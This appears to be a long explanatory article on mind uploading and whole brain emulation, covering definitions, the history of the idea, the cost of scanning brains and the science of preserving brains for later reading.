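# Mind uploading and whole brain emulation as a future for humans

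## What is mind uploading, and what does it assume?

Mind uploading is the proposed transfer of a person into digital form. Technicians would scan the person's brain in very fine detail, build a computer model of it and run the model. If everything worked, the result would think, remember and talk as the person did. The biological person is the original, and the digital person is the upload. These terms leave open whether the two are the same person. Nobody has done this to a human or even a mouse. The better models so far are of worms, fish larvae and flies, and Maximilian Schons, in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* (2025), regards none of them as fully accurate.

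Mind uploading depends on whole brain emulation, a computer model that reproduces a brain's behaviour by reproducing its inner causal workings at some chosen level of detail. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a roadmap from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute whose definitions researchers still use, treats "uploading" as an informal name for the same thing. The word is more useful if it refers only to emulating one particular person, usually in the hope that this person will outlive their body. Under that definition, a neuroscientist who emulates a fly's brain to study how flies feed is not uploading, and neither is a hospital that might one day test drugs on an emulated human brain, if it doesn't matter whose brain it was.

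A neuron is a nerve cell that takes in signals from other cells and sends out its own. A synapse is the junction where one neuron passes a signal to another, usually by releasing a chemical. A spike is an electrical pulse, about a thousandth of a second long, that a neuron fires when its inputs push it over a threshold. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons. Lent (2025) defends this figure in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons* against critics of its sample size and method. The number of synapses is much less certain. AI Impacts' *Scale of the Human Brain* gives a range of 180 to 320 trillion, or about 2,000 to 4,000 per neuron.

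The connectome is the complete map of which neurons connect to which, synapse by synapse. Uploading a person would almost certainly require it, and probably more. In *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, Linssen and Koene (2025) also count ion concentrations, receptor density and the chemical tags on proteins as parts of a brain's state, none of which the connectome includes.

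### Simulation and emulation

A model can match what a brain does without working the way a brain works. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, a technical survey of the field by Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), defines a simulation as a model that gives the same outputs as the target system for the same inputs and starting conditions, whatever goes on inside it. An emulation gives those outputs by implementing the same internal causal dynamics, at a chosen level of biological detail.

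In their example, somebody trains a large language model on everything a woman wrote in her diary. The model may copy her style and opinions very well. But if asked about a childhood holiday she never wrote down, it will most likely make one up, because a diary holds far too little information to specify the brain that produced it. An emulation of her brain would either retrieve the memory or report that there was none. The diary model is a digital reconstruction, an imitation of a person built from records without reading the brain.

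Sandberg and Bostrom put the distinction in symbols. Take a system whose state x changes by a rule f in response to inputs I, and which produces outputs O by a rule g:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)),  O(t) = g(x(t))

A second system, with its own state X and rules F and G, simulates the first if it starts from nearly the same state, receives the same inputs and gives nearly the same outputs. It emulates the first only if F is also the same rule as f, apart from a one-to-one relabelling of the states. The outputs then agree because the two systems' internal states change in the same way, rather than because G was designed to make the outputs match.

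Read strictly, this definition is too demanding for a brain emulation to meet. Even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so that a tiny error in the starting state grows until the copy and the original diverge. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a softer standard, which is that the errors in the model should be smaller than the noise already present in the brain. An emulation that met this standard would do something the original might have done, so it could order tea on a morning when the original would have ordered coffee and still count as a successful upload.

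Usage of "brain simulation" varies, even within one author's work. Schons calls language models brain simulation models in his guide, and said much the same in May 2026 in the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*. But in *Building Brains on a Computer*, he denies that they are brain simulators because their architecture is not the brain's. He never counts them as emulations, which is what matters for uploading.

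Zanichelli and colleagues also set a floor, which they name a "minimal brain emulation". As they sum it up on the survey's website, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, a model reaches the floor if it meets all of these conditions:

- it covers approximately all of the brain's neurons;
- its wiring follows an accurate connectome, down to single synapses;
- it includes a diversity of cell types;
- it represents each neuron at least as a "point neuron", a set of equations that treats the whole cell as a single electrical point and ignores its branches;
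- it runs at the timescale on which neurons spike.

In 2024 a team at Fudan University in China simulated all 86 billion neurons of a human brain on a supercomputer. But the team had no human connectome to work from, because none exists. Schons recounts that they extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan of one author's head, which was far too coarse to show individual cells, and gave each neuron 600 synapses on average, well below the real number. Because the model lacked the brain's actual wiring, it did not meet the minimum conditions.

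The threshold for a "whole" brain is a convention, and the same team has published two versions. The text of the survey sets it at 90% of the neurons in the target brain, while the later website sets it at 95% of neurons across 95% of brain volume. A model of a human brain could leave out about 8.6 billion neurons under the older threshold and 4.3 billion under the newer one. By these percentages alone, a model could meet either threshold without a hippocampus, a small structure that people need to form new memories.

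Meeting the minimum does not make an emulation accurate. Zanichelli and colleagues treat faithfulness as a separate quantity, which researchers measure by comparing the model's predictions with the living brain. The website's summary of the minimum also leaves out learning. Schons uses a stricter working definition in his guide, which requires neurons with internal structure, connections that grow and wither, interacting chemical signalling systems and a virtual body. An upload would need at least some of these features, since a person with frozen synapses could presumably hold a conversation but keep no lasting memory of it.

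### From a brain to a running model

Emulating a brain takes three steps: scanning the brain, building a model from the scan, and running the model with a body and surroundings.

Reading a brain at the level of synapses currently requires dead tissue. Researchers fix the brain chemically, cut it into sections often only tens of nanometres thick and image every section. Uploading a person this way is called destructive uploading because the original brain does not survive. Some writers instead propose gradual uploading, in which artificial parts replace those of a living brain one after another. Zanichelli and colleagues want recordings from the living brain in addition to scans, because a connectome shows which neurons connect but not how each one responds. They expect complete recordings to remain extremely difficult in any mammal for the foreseeable future. Anyone reading a human brain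 will therefore have to infer much of its cells' behaviour from their appearance.

To make a model, software traces each neuron through the stack of images, finds its synapses, sorts the cells into types and estimates the numbers needed for each cell's equations. Some of the knowledge this requires is specific to one brain, such as which neurons connect and how strongly. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a memo on the forum LessWrong, compares this to knowing the weights of an artificial neural network, which are the numbers it stores as a result of training. The rest is general knowledge about how each type of neuron responds to a signal and about the update rules by which neurons and synapses change with experience. Researchers can work out the general part on other brains, including those of flies and fish, long before they scan any particular person.

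According to Sandberg and Bostrom, builders could emulate a person's brain without understanding how it produces intelligence. A technician can similarly copy a program bit for bit without being able to read the code. The builders would need a full inventory of the brain's parts and correct rules for how neighbouring parts affect one another. Sandberg and Bostrom concede that some understanding is necessary in practice, if only to know which data to collect and whether the emulation works.

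The running model then needs a body, either simulated or robotic, and surroundings to sense. A computer has to turn the model's motor signals into speech or movement, and turn light, sound and hormones into signals that the modelled neurons can receive. How much of a body the model needs is an open question. Sandberg and Bostrom assume that simulating the brain and some parts of the body will be enough.

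### Four claims in one

A person who says that science will one day upload us is making at least four claims:

- somebody can copy a human brain in enough detail;
- the running copy would behave like the person;
- the running copy would be conscious, so that it would feel like something to be it;
- the running copy would *be* that person.

Sandberg and Bostrom list separate levels of success for an emulation that retains one individual's memories and skills, one that has experiences, and one that continues the original's life. They say it is not obvious how these levels relate, and they set consciousness and identity aside. Zanichelli and colleagues also set aside both questions. A better fly model therefore provides evidence about copying and behaviour, but hardly any about consciousness or identity.

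Even a complete record of a brain may not reproduce its behaviour if the model's update rules, which determine how its state changes from moment to moment, are wrong. Suppose a retired teacher, Irene, signs up for uploading, and after her death technicians preserve her brain and record everything that matters, including every synapse and receptor. With the wrong rules, the model could go into something like a seizure when they start it. Something similar has already happened on a small scale. Biologists published a wiring diagram of the roundworm *C. elegans* in 1986, but Schons reports that today's digital worms still have a limited and often inaccurate range of behaviour.

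Suppose later researchers fix the rules. Irene's upload now asks after her sister's bad knee and corrects her nephew's grammar, and the family cannot tell its replies from hers. It still might not feel anything. The physicist Adrian Kent notes in *Replication Ethics* (2017) that even a complete match in behaviour would not show that an emulation is conscious, unless one already holds a functionalist view of consciousness. One can imagine theories on which the physical material also matters.

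In another version of the story, we assume that the upload is conscious and that the scan was harmless, so Irene is still alive. She wakes up in the clinic with a headache while the upload wakes up in its virtual room, and both remember the same childhood. If Irene learns that she will die next week, can she look forward to the upload's long future as her own? Sandberg and Bostrom's highest level of success requires that the original could rationally care about the upload's future in this way. Kent thinks even a conscious emulation could fail this test. Theories of personal identity differ on whether it would. Some count the continuation of a person's memories and character as survival, while others require the same living body or brain.

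Asking the upload whether Irene survived will not help much. In *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025), a survey of people who work on preserving bodies and brains for possible revival, one respondent observed that a faithful emulation of someone enthusiastic about surviving this way would, by definition, still be enthusiastic. If Irene believed that uploading would save her, her upload will say that it did, and that answer is just more behaviour that matches hers.

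The claims also don't form a sequence in which each depends on the one before. A good enough digital reconstruction might fool Irene's nephew for an evening even if nobody had ever read her brain, so behaviour can match, at least for a while, without any copying. An emulation might also show every ability typical of humans, and perhaps be conscious, without resembling any particular person.

### What the claims rest on

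The claims about copying and behaviour depend on assumptions that experiments could overturn. One is that a computer can compute everything the brain does, or at least everything that affects behaviour. Sandberg and Bostrom appeal to the physical Church–Turing thesis, according to which a Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer) can compute every function that a physical system can. They add that this would not show that people could build a machine able to do the computation in practice.

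The feasibility of whole brain emulation depends on what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, which means that small-scale events affect large-scale ones only in bulk. Lasers have this property, so engineers can predict how a laser's light will grow and fade without following each atom. Turbulent fluids lack it, because the fine detail keeps altering the large-scale flow. If brains have scale separation at some level, perhaps that of the synapse or the concentrations of molecules around it, an emulation can ignore everything finer. If they don't have it at any level, Sandberg and Bostrom accept that whole brain emulation is infeasible.

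Uploading also raises assumptions about consciousness. Functionalism is the view that a mind consists in what its parts do, whatever they are made of. Substrate independence is the claim that a mind can run on different materials, such as silicon or living cells. *A theory of neural emulators* (2024) draws on the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between what a system computes, the procedure it follows, and the hardware that carries out the procedure. Newton's method for square roots is the standard illustration. To find the square root of 2, one can start with a guess of 1.5, divide 2 by the guess to get about 1.333, average the two numbers to get about 1.417, which is already close, and then repeat the steps with the new number. A pocket calculator and a clerk with a pencil can both follow this procedure and get the same answer. Functionalists think that minds, too, can run on different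 hardware. Opponents reply that an example from arithmetic is a poor guide to whether this is true of feeling.

An upload could do Irene's old job and convince her friends even if both doctrines were false. Sandberg and Bostrom bring in multiple realizability, the idea that different physical states can produce the same mental state, only when they reach the level at which the emulation has experiences. Even someone who accepts all of this still has to say which brain processes matter for experience. A model might reproduce every spike but leave out the chemistry inside the cells. *A theory of neural emulators* finds nothing in physics to rule out a conscious emulation, but it identifies the level of detail at which consciousness would appear as the central unknown.

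## Where did the idea come from, and who has worked for it?

Plans for using machines to outlive the body are older than the computer. In *The World, the Flesh & the Devil* (1929), the crystallographer J. D. Bernal imagined a physiologist who breaks his neck and must give up either his body or his life. His brain could live on if surgeons supplied it with blood and connected its nerves to apparatus. In the mature version of the scheme, the brain floats in a short cylinder with an artificial heart, lungs and gut, and sees through telescopes and microscopes. Bernal asked readers to treat all this as a fable, though he pointed out that somebody had already tried the first step on a dog. People would spend their first 60 to 120 years in an ordinary body, and the cylinder would then postpone death by three hundred or perhaps a thousand years.

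A brain in a cylinder still wears out, so one of Bernal's remedies was to link several brains and let each one's memories pass into a shared store before it died. He also thought that synthetic parts could replace brain cells without breaking the continuity of consciousness. He gave no argument for this, but it is the central idea of gradual uploading.

In 1971 George Martin, a pathologist at the University of Washington who studied ageing, suggested reading a brain's contents and running them elsewhere, in a short paper called "Brief proposal on immortality". Bernal had never suggested this. The blog post *First mind uploading proposal, 1971* (2010) reprints the key passage. Martin assumed that future scientists would find a way to "read out" the information stored in brains preserved by cold, and would transfer it to computers far faster than our neurons. Arthur C. Clarke had used a similar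 idea in fiction some years earlier without going into details. Martin called the final step pure science fiction. His interim solution was to preserve brains until the technology arrived. This assumed that science would keep growing and that humanity would not destroy itself first, which he called articles of faith.

### Moravec and the fear of being left behind

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, gave the idea a timetable in his book *Mind Children* (1988). In *After Life*, an article adapted from the book, Moravec (1989) expected machines to overtake human intelligence and thought that a long life would lose much of its point if we spent it listening to them explain their discoveries in baby talk. He thought genetic engineering would not help enough, because even an improved human would still be made of protein and think with slow neurons. He wanted people to participate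 fully alongside the machines, which meant moving their minds into better hardware.

Moravec based his timetable on the retina, the part of the nervous system that scientists understood best. About a million nerve fibres leave the retina, each carrying some ten results a second, and a computer vision program needed at least 100 instructions to calculate each result. A machine would therefore need about a billion instructions a second to do the retina's work. The brain has about 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina but 100,000 times the volume, so Moravec multiplied by 10,000 to get 10 trillion instructions a second for the whole brain. Computing power had been getting a thousand times cheaper every twenty years. At that rate, a supercomputer would match the brain soon after 2010 and a personal computer around 2030.

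Moravec's estimate is for a machine that does the brain's job by the most efficient method. An emulation also has to reproduce the neurons, and Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a human-scale model would need about 10 billion billion operations a second, a million times Moravec's figure. His calculation also doesn't predict how fast anyone will learn to read a brain. Even so, hardware trends set the expectations for uploading. In *Moravec's Mind Age*, Easton (1997) summarized Moravec's 1988 book as proposing that people could transfer minds into computers within about 50 years.

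By 1993 Moravec was presenting the idea to the general public, with the more familiar motive of avoiding death. He and the science fiction writer Frederik Pohl wrote *Souls in Silicon* (Pohl and Moravec, 1993), a story-essay for the magazine *Omni* about an executive of nearly 90 whose doctor gives him six months to live. Surgeons connect the man's brain to a computer that learns to take over from it, and he goes back to work. Pohl and Moravec set the story between 2013 and 2043, but conceded that the connection they described would miss important parts of the brain.

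### Mailing lists and volunteers

The people who took up the idea in the 1990s mostly met online. *A double feature on the Extropians*, a forum post about one such group, describes its members as techno-optimist libertarians and transhumanists, people who hoped to use technology to overcome the limits of human biology. It lists the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky among the prominent members. The Observer's *The Tommorow People* (1995) treated the Extropians as a curiosity. Its reporter leafed through the group's magazine and found articles on immortality and time travel, along with Hanson's theories about the social consequences of uploading, a subject that most neuroscientists would not have touched. The reporter traced the group's outlook to computing, Ayn Rand, Friedrich Hayek and the self-help and work-out culture of earlier decades.

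A smaller group tried to do some of the science. In *Get Involved*, Strout (1996) announced that he had "tentatively formed" a Mind Uploading Research Group of students, amateurs and professionals. He wanted readers to skim the journals for relevant articles, neurobiologists to supply real data, physicists to follow scanner technology and programmers to turn algorithms into usable software. The list is a reasonable outline of the work that emulation needs, but Strout offered no laboratory or money.

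By March 2000 the neuroscientist Randal Koene had set up an official site for the group, which also served a "Whole Brain Emulation research project". Koene appears to have coined the term "whole brain emulation". The site's introduction compared uploading to the medicine that had raised the average lifespan from 30 years to between 75 and 80. In *minduploading.org*, den Otter (2000) recommended the site to the Extropians' mailing list during an argument about whether uploads or AI should come first. He wrote that "personal survival is what really counts", though he allowed that uploading was also a route to superintelligence.

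People seem to have come to the subject through popular books as much as through neuroscience. In *Bulletin on the Status of Mind Uploading*, Leitl (2002) answered a reader who had thought uploading too fanciful until he read Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. Leitl himself came to it through science fiction and cybernetics, and decided as a teenager that it might be feasible.

### Oxford, and the organisations that followed

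In 2007 a working group met at Oxford to discuss what emulating a human brain would require. Koene contributed, and Bostrom, by then at the university's Future of Humanity Institute, wrote up the results with Anders Sandberg as the 2008 roadmap. It set out the levels of detail at which one might copy a brain and the technology each would need. Zanichelli and colleagues describe it as the field's reference document. Sandberg and Bostrom described whole brain emulation as the logical endpoint of computational neuroscience, so a scientist with no wish to live forever could read the roadmap as a research programme.

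The wish to survive still motivated some people in the field. Koene co-founded Carboncopies, an organisation for research on "substrate-independent minds". The neuroscientist Ken Hayworth started the Brain Preservation Foundation, which offered a prize to anyone who could preserve a brain with its connectome intact. Air & Space's *The Quest to Upload Your Mind Into the Digital Space* reports that Hayworth wanted to be alive in 100 years and, at 43, did not expect to live that long without help. If preservation works, the brains of people who die before uploading is possible could be kept until it is, much as Martin had proposed.

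The prize gave researchers a goal they could reach within a few years and verify with a microscope. Scientific American's *Can Our Minds Live Forever* describes one pair of contenders, Gregory Fahy and Robert McIntyre. Fahy's team had already cooled a rabbit kidney to −135 °C, rewarmed it and transplanted it successfully. The foundation eventually awarded $80,000 for a pig's brain preserved with its synapses intact. In 2018 a startup called Nectome proposed preserving terminally ill people in a similar way. It would pump preservative chemicals into them while they were alive under anaesthetic, which would kill them.

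The Russian entrepreneur Dmitry Itskov made the boldest promises. He founded the 2045 Initiative in February 2011 to transfer people's personalities to non-biological "carriers" and extend life as far as immortality. He also published dates:

| Target date | Goal | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2015–2020 | a robot body that a person controls through a brain–computer interface | missed |
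| 2020–2025 | a life-support system for a human brain inside a robot | missed |
| 2030–2035 | a computer model of a brain and its consciousness, and a way to transfer a person into it | not yet due |
| 2045 | holographic bodies | not yet due |

The second goal is more or less Bernal's cylinder. The closest thing to the first is a brain implant such as Neuralink's, which the company first put into a person in 2024, but that implant is meant to help people with paralysis and does not provide a second body. The geneticist George Church complained in 2013 that Itskov's plan had too many gaps to count as a real road map. Martine Rothblatt, an entrepreneur with her own scheme for preserving people through their records, thought the plan no wilder than liver and kidney transplants had seemed in the early 1960s. But surgeons were already transplanting organs in that period, whereas nobody had emulated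 even a worm by 2011.

### Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project

Henry Markram, a mainstream neuroscientist, made the promise that most shaped the field's reputation. In 2005 he started the Blue Brain Project at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne to build a digital reconstruction of a rodent's brain, which would speed up research on real ones. The project was not meant to help anyone survive. In 2009, after simulating part of a rat's brain, Markram said that a detailed, functional artificial human brain was possible within ten years. The European Union took up related goals in its Human Brain Project, which began in 2013 under his direction with roughly €1 billion to spend over a decade. Within two years critics had condemned the project's management and its inflated claims, and Markram was leaving as director.

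The ten years ended in 2019 without an artificial human brain. Schons credits the effort with useful tools and data, and writes that several of its original goals "proved harder to reach than expected". This understates the shortfall. The partial rat models that Blue Brain published had up to about 4.2 million neurons. That is around 2% of a rat's brain, by Schons's figures for rodents, and one neuron for every 20,000 in a human's.

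Better management would probably not have helped the Human Brain Project keep its original promise, because the data it needed did not exist. Even in 2025, the largest piece of rodent brain that anyone had imaged in enough detail to trace its wiring was about a cubic millimetre, so modellers had to make assumptions about how most of their neurons connected. In his article for Asimov Press, Schons cites a later Wellcome Trust estimate that mapping a single mouse brain would cost $200–300 million for the imaging and another $7–21 billion for people to check the software's tracing. That is far more than the project's entire budget.

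How much the episode damaged the field is hard to measure. Schons opens his guide by answering critics he expects to cite Blue Brain and the digital worms, which are still unconvincing. He replies that researchers in 2005 had no reconstructed insect brains to build on and now they do. He recalls that his own doubts came from the Wellcome estimate, which made brain emulation seem absurd to him. Sceptics could therefore have reached the same conclusion from the price of the data, even if they had not heard of Markram.

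### Who works on it now, and why

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. Including people in overlapping parts of neuroscience, hardware and software probably brings the total to no more than 5,000. These are informed guesses from people inside the field, who admit that the numbers are hard to estimate and hope that their survey will attract recruits. Whom to count is also a matter of judgement. For example, a biologist who maps a fly's neurons to learn how flies groom themselves may have no interest in emulation but still produces data that it needs.

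The reasons researchers give in public have changed a lot since Strout's appeal. Zanichelli and colleagues list basic insight into perception and memory, faster testing of treatments for neurological and psychiatric illness, and AI systems built more like us, which might be easier to align with human values. They don't list personal survival. Schons makes an economic case. He compares brain emulation with the Human Genome Project, which by one estimate returned its cost 140-fold, and suggests that engineers could learn from the fruit fly how to compute with very little energy. He mentions uploading, but as something that excites technology optimists and television writers.

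Some of this change may be in how researchers present their work. Those applying for public money have good reason to talk about psychiatric drugs rather than living to 300, so their published aims are poor evidence of what they privately hope for. There is also some continuity in the people involved, as Zanichelli and colleagues thank both Sandberg and Hayworth for their help. But the work itself has moved towards flies, fish and mice, and it would be worth doing even if no human were ever uploaded.

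The field has also become more respectable. According to the Allen Institute, a neuroscience centre in Seattle, scientists now expect that a human brain will eventually be emulated, though probably not for a few decades. The institute said this when announcing the survey, and one of the survey's five authors works there, so the claim is a view from within the field rather than the result of a poll of neuroscientists.

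Making AI safer is the newest motive to attract sustained attention, although the Extropians were already arguing about uploads and AI in 2000. The hope is that emulated people could supply large amounts of trustworthy human thinking while others build machines more capable than we are. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* examines whether this is realistic. It focuses on what emulations could do to reduce the risks of the AI transition, and sets aside even whether they would have moral status.

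## How could a human brain be read?

Destructive uploading would map a person's brain with the procedure that neuroscientists already use on small animals. The alternatives are to replace a living brain piece by piece or to scan it without harming it.

### Slicing a dead brain

Technicians first fix the brain by pumping aldehydes, such as formaldehyde, through its blood vessels. These chemicals link neighbouring proteins together, which stops decay and holds the tissue in place. Any region the fluid doesn't reach begins to decompose, and no later step can repair it.

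The technicians then stain the tissue, embed it in resin and cut it into very thin sections. An electron microscope photographs each section, and software stacks the photographs into a block of voxels, the three-dimensional equivalent of pixels. Schons estimates that each voxel must be about 10 nanometres on each side (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre). A lost or torn section leaves a gap in every nerve fibre that crossed it. No existing machine is big enough to cut a whole human brain into such thin sections, so technicians would have to divide it into blocks and match up the severed fibres afterwards.

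The software that traces the neurons sometimes splits one neuron into pieces or merges two, and people have to scroll through the images to correct it. Schons reports that this proofreading takes 20 to 30 minutes for a fly's neuron and 40 hours or more for a mouse's. At 40 hours each, the neurons of one human brain would take 1.7 billion years of full-time work. Google Research's PATHFINDER, a program trained on thousands of verified neurons to recognise what a real one looks like, cuts the human labour about 80-fold, which would still leave some 21 million years of work.

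Even a perfect trace would give only the wiring. Zanichelli and colleagues point out that electron microscopy shows very little about molecules such as the receptors at a synapse and the channels in a neuron's membrane, which determine how strongly the synapse acts and how easily the neuron fires.

### Time and money

An adult human brain has a volume of roughly 1.2 million cubic millimetres. If each voxel is 10 nanometres wide, a cubic millimetre contains 10^15 voxels and the whole brain contains about 1.2 × 10^21. A microscope that read 200 million voxels a second would take about 190,000 years to image the brain. To finish in ten years, a laboratory would need about 19,000 of these microscopes running continuously.

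The Wellcome Trust's plan for a mouse brain leads to a similar estimate. According to Schons, it called for 20 electron microscopes running for about five years, or 100 machine-years. A human brain has around 2,400 times the volume of a mouse's, so at the same rate it would take about 240,000 machine-years.

Storage would be a problem too. In 2024 a team led by researchers at Harvard imaged a cubic millimetre of human brain that surgeons had removed from a patient with epilepsy. The team cut the sample into more than 5,000 sections and produced 1,400 terabytes of data, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Afterlife*. Scanning a whole brain at that rate would produce 1.7 billion terabytes.

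Costs have fallen a long way, though mostly for small animals. Schons gives these figures:

| Brain | Cost per neuron |
|---|---|
| *C. elegans*, first connectome (1986) | about $16,500 |
| Small animals such as fruit flies, recent projects | about $100 |
| Rodents, proofreading alone | about $1,000 |
| Mouse, if the whole project is to cost $1 billion | $10 |
| Human, if the whole project is to cost $1 billion | $0.01 |

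At the current price for rodent brains, proofreading one human brain would cost $86 trillion. Schons expects software to take over nearly all of this work in the coming years. On that assumption, he estimates that the first mouse connectome would cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars and later ones tens of millions. He multiplies by 1,000 to get about $100 billion for the first human brain and tens of billions for each later one.

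His multiplier roughly matches the ratio of neuron counts. Imaging costs depend more on volume, which would make the human figure two or three times higher. But he also assumes today's prices for microscopes and storage, which may fall. Neuroscientists might learn a great deal from one human connectome, but for uploading, the price of later scans matters more than that of the first, because each person would need a scan of their own brain.

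### Swelling the tissue

Expansion microscopy, first reported in 2015, uses an ordinary light microscope instead of an electron microscope. A light microscope cannot separate details closer together than about 200 nanometres, so researchers fill the tissue with a polymer like the absorbent material in nappies, then make the tissue swell to 20 times its width. Details that were 10 nanometres apart are then 200 nanometres apart, and the microscope can resolve them. Fluorescent labels can also mark particular proteins, such as receptors, which provides some of the molecular information that electron microscopy misses.

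Swelling the brain doesn't reduce the number of voxels, because the microscope has to image a much larger object. A 1.2-litre brain would become nearly 10,000 litres of gel. Any saving has to come from cheaper microscopes and easier tracing.

E11 Bio, a non-profit research organisation, is working on tracing neurons. It gives each neuron its own combination of proteins, a "barcode" that coloured antibodies make visible. If two fragments carry the same barcode, software can join them even when it has lost track of the fibre between them. Each protein is either present or absent, so 37 proteins allow 137 billion combinations, more than the number of neurons in a human brain. Fewer proteins would be enough if only neighbouring cells had to differ.

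This method is difficult to use for uploading because neurons have to make these proteins themselves. Researchers deliver the necessary genes to living mice. A person who wanted a barcoded brain would need gene therapy before death that reached almost every neuron.

### Preserving a brain until someone can scan it

Nobody can scan a human brain yet, and a scan might take decades once it began. The tissue would have to last at least that long without changing.

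*Biostasis*, a research roadmap, distinguishes preservation by cold alone from preservation with aldehydes. In the cold-only method, technicians replace much of the brain's water with cryoprotectants, chemicals that work like antifreeze, and cool the brain until it vitrifies, or turns into a glass without forming ice. The cryoprotectants also pull water out of the brain, which shrinks it. *Functional recovery of the adult murine hippocampus after cryopreservation by vitrification* reports successfully vitrifying slices of mouse brain. But when the researchers loaded a whole brain with cryoprotectants gradually, as they had the slices, it shrank to 44.5% of its normal mass and they could get no response from its synapses. Another group vitrified rabbit brains without aldehydes, and the shrinkage obscured the anatomy. Adding water back restored some of it, but *Honey, I shrunk the brain*, a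 commentary on that work, notes that some neurons "exploded" as the cryoprotectant came out.

In aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation, technicians first fix the brain with aldehydes, which hold the tissue in place. They can then add cryoprotectants slowly enough to avoid shrinking the tissue before vitrifying it. Fixation kills the brain, so the method suits people who expect their brains to be scanned, not those who hope doctors will revive the original brain.

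Aurelia Song, who developed the method with Fahy, describes how it won the Brain Preservation Prize in *Independent verification by the Brain Preservation Foundation* (Song, 2026). She says Hayworth watched her preserve a rabbit and a pig over three days and put tamper-proof stickers on the samples whenever he left them. He then imaged samples from randomly chosen regions himself. He and the neuroscientist Sebastian Seung traced neurons through the images and agreed that she had won. The test was careful, but nobody can image a whole pig brain at that resolution, so Song's claim that every synapse was intact is an inference from the samples.

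The prize-winning animals were also under anaesthetic when the pumps took over from their hearts. The law does not allow this with people, so Nectome, the company Song co-founded, has spent years adapting the method to start after death. But blood vessels in the brain soon become hard to flush. Song originally hoped for a window of two hours. When she perfused the brain of a 46-year-old donor about 90 minutes after he died, some regions received no fluid, and Hayworth judged that even a well-perfused region was not traceable. Experiments on rats later suggested a limit of 12 minutes, with a blood thinner given beforehand.

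Nectome's latest results, from pigs, look much better. According to the abstract reproduced in Lifeboat Foundation's *Ultrastructural preservation of a whole large mammal brain*, whole brains are traceable if technicians begin washing out the blood within about 14 minutes of cardiac arrest. The 2026 preprint has not yet passed peer review. Song describes a demonstration on a rat for Andrew Critch of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which supports work on humanity's long-term survival. Nectome kept half of the rat's brain at −32 °C for 12 hours and the other half in an oven at 60 °C. Critch chose slices at random, had a Berkeley laboratory image them, and found both halves traceable and almost equally well preserved. He consulted several neuroscientists, but he was deciding whether to recommend an investment, not running a blinded study.

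If Irene, the retired teacher, dies in her sleep and her nephew finds her at breakfast, Nectome's method cannot preserve her brain to the company's own standard. She would have to plan her death, with the team waiting in the building. Nectome intends to work with people who use Oregon's assisted-dying law. It has not yet published evidence of a human brain preserved well enough for its connections to be traced.

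Other recent human cases show what can go wrong. In *Organ donation and brain preservation after assisted dying*, pathologists performed the autopsy 20 hours after death and soaked the brain in fixative for two weeks. They could still make out synapses, but the surrounding tissue was full of small holes. *Perfusion quality does not necessarily predict ultrastructural preservation after hyperosmotic brain perfusion* (Slaughter, Garrood and colleagues, 2026) examined three human brains and one dog brain that looked adequately perfused to the naked eye and on medical scans. Electron microscopy showed that the cells had shrunk and their membranes were distorted. A company could therefore wrongly believe it had preserved a client well unless it examined tissue samples under an electron microscope.

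A brain that people can't trace today might still be readable later, because future software could use the debris around a damaged fibre to work out where it used to run. Nobody knows how much damage would make this impossible, so Hayworth and Song insist on tissue that people can trace today.

### Would a preserved brain still hold the person?

Long-term memories don't seem to need continuous brain activity. *Structural brain preservation* cites operations in which surgeons cool a patient until the brain's electrical activity stops, with no major effect on long-term memory or personality. The memories must therefore persist in some physical structure, but these operations don't show which structure, or whether aldehydes preserve it.

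Between August and October 2024, Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025, *What are memories made of?*) received survey responses from 33 specialists in the physical basis of memory and 279 people with abstracts at a computational neuroscience conference. The median respondent gave a 41% chance that somebody could in theory decode at least some long-term memories from a brain perfectly preserved by aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation. The answers clustered around 10% and 75%, so the median is a poor summary of them.

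Respondents then estimated the probability of a full emulation that reproduced the animal's long-term memory behaviour. The median estimate was 40% if its makers had the preserved brain and general recordings from other members of the species, and 62% if they also had recordings from the same brain while it was alive. Most respondents (70.5%) agreed that long-term memory consists mainly of lasting changes in connections and synaptic strengths, but respondents disagreed on how fine a scan would have to be.

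The same three researchers surveyed 334 American physicians in October 2025, 150 in primary care and the rest in other specialties. *Physician estimates of the feasibility of preserving the dying for future revival* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2026) reports their answers about a hypothetical patient preserved within minutes of cardiac arrest, with brain structure intact down to the synapse. The median physician gave a 25.5% chance that the brain still held a significant amount of the information needed for memory and personality, so that revival might one day be possible. When asked more generally, 27.9% found eventual revival plausible and 47.0% implausible. Gizmodo's *Neurosurgeons are weirdly optimistic about cryonics for life extension, survey finds* highlighted a median of 72% among neurosurgeons, but the survey capped that group at 40, and the paper describes the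 answers as roughly consistent across specialties.

The physicians gave lower estimates than the neuroscientists, but they were also asked about a harder task, since keeping enough of a person to revive is harder than decoding "at least some" memories. Only 12.1% of the memory specialists and 7.3% of the conference group responded, and two of the three authors work for organisations involved in brain preservation. More importantly, both surveys assumed excellent preservation, so Irene's chances would be lower because someone would first have to achieve it.

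### Replacing a living brain

Gradual uploading avoids having to preserve the brain. In *Mind Children*, Moravec imagined a robot surgeon operating on a patient who stays awake. The surgeon's hand, covered in microscopic instruments, scans the top layer of the brain and records its signals. A computer builds a model of that layer. The patient presses a button to switch between the model and the real tissue, and the surgeon adjusts the model until the patient notices no difference. The surgeon then connects the model permanently, removes the real layer, and starts on the next one. When the skull is empty, the computer is running the whole mind, and the surgeon connects it to a new body.

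Each layer needs a complete scan of living tissue and a working model, so the surgeon has to solve most of the problems of emulation during the operation. The button is also a weak test, because a patient could report that nothing had changed even though the model had lost a memory they weren't thinking about at the time.

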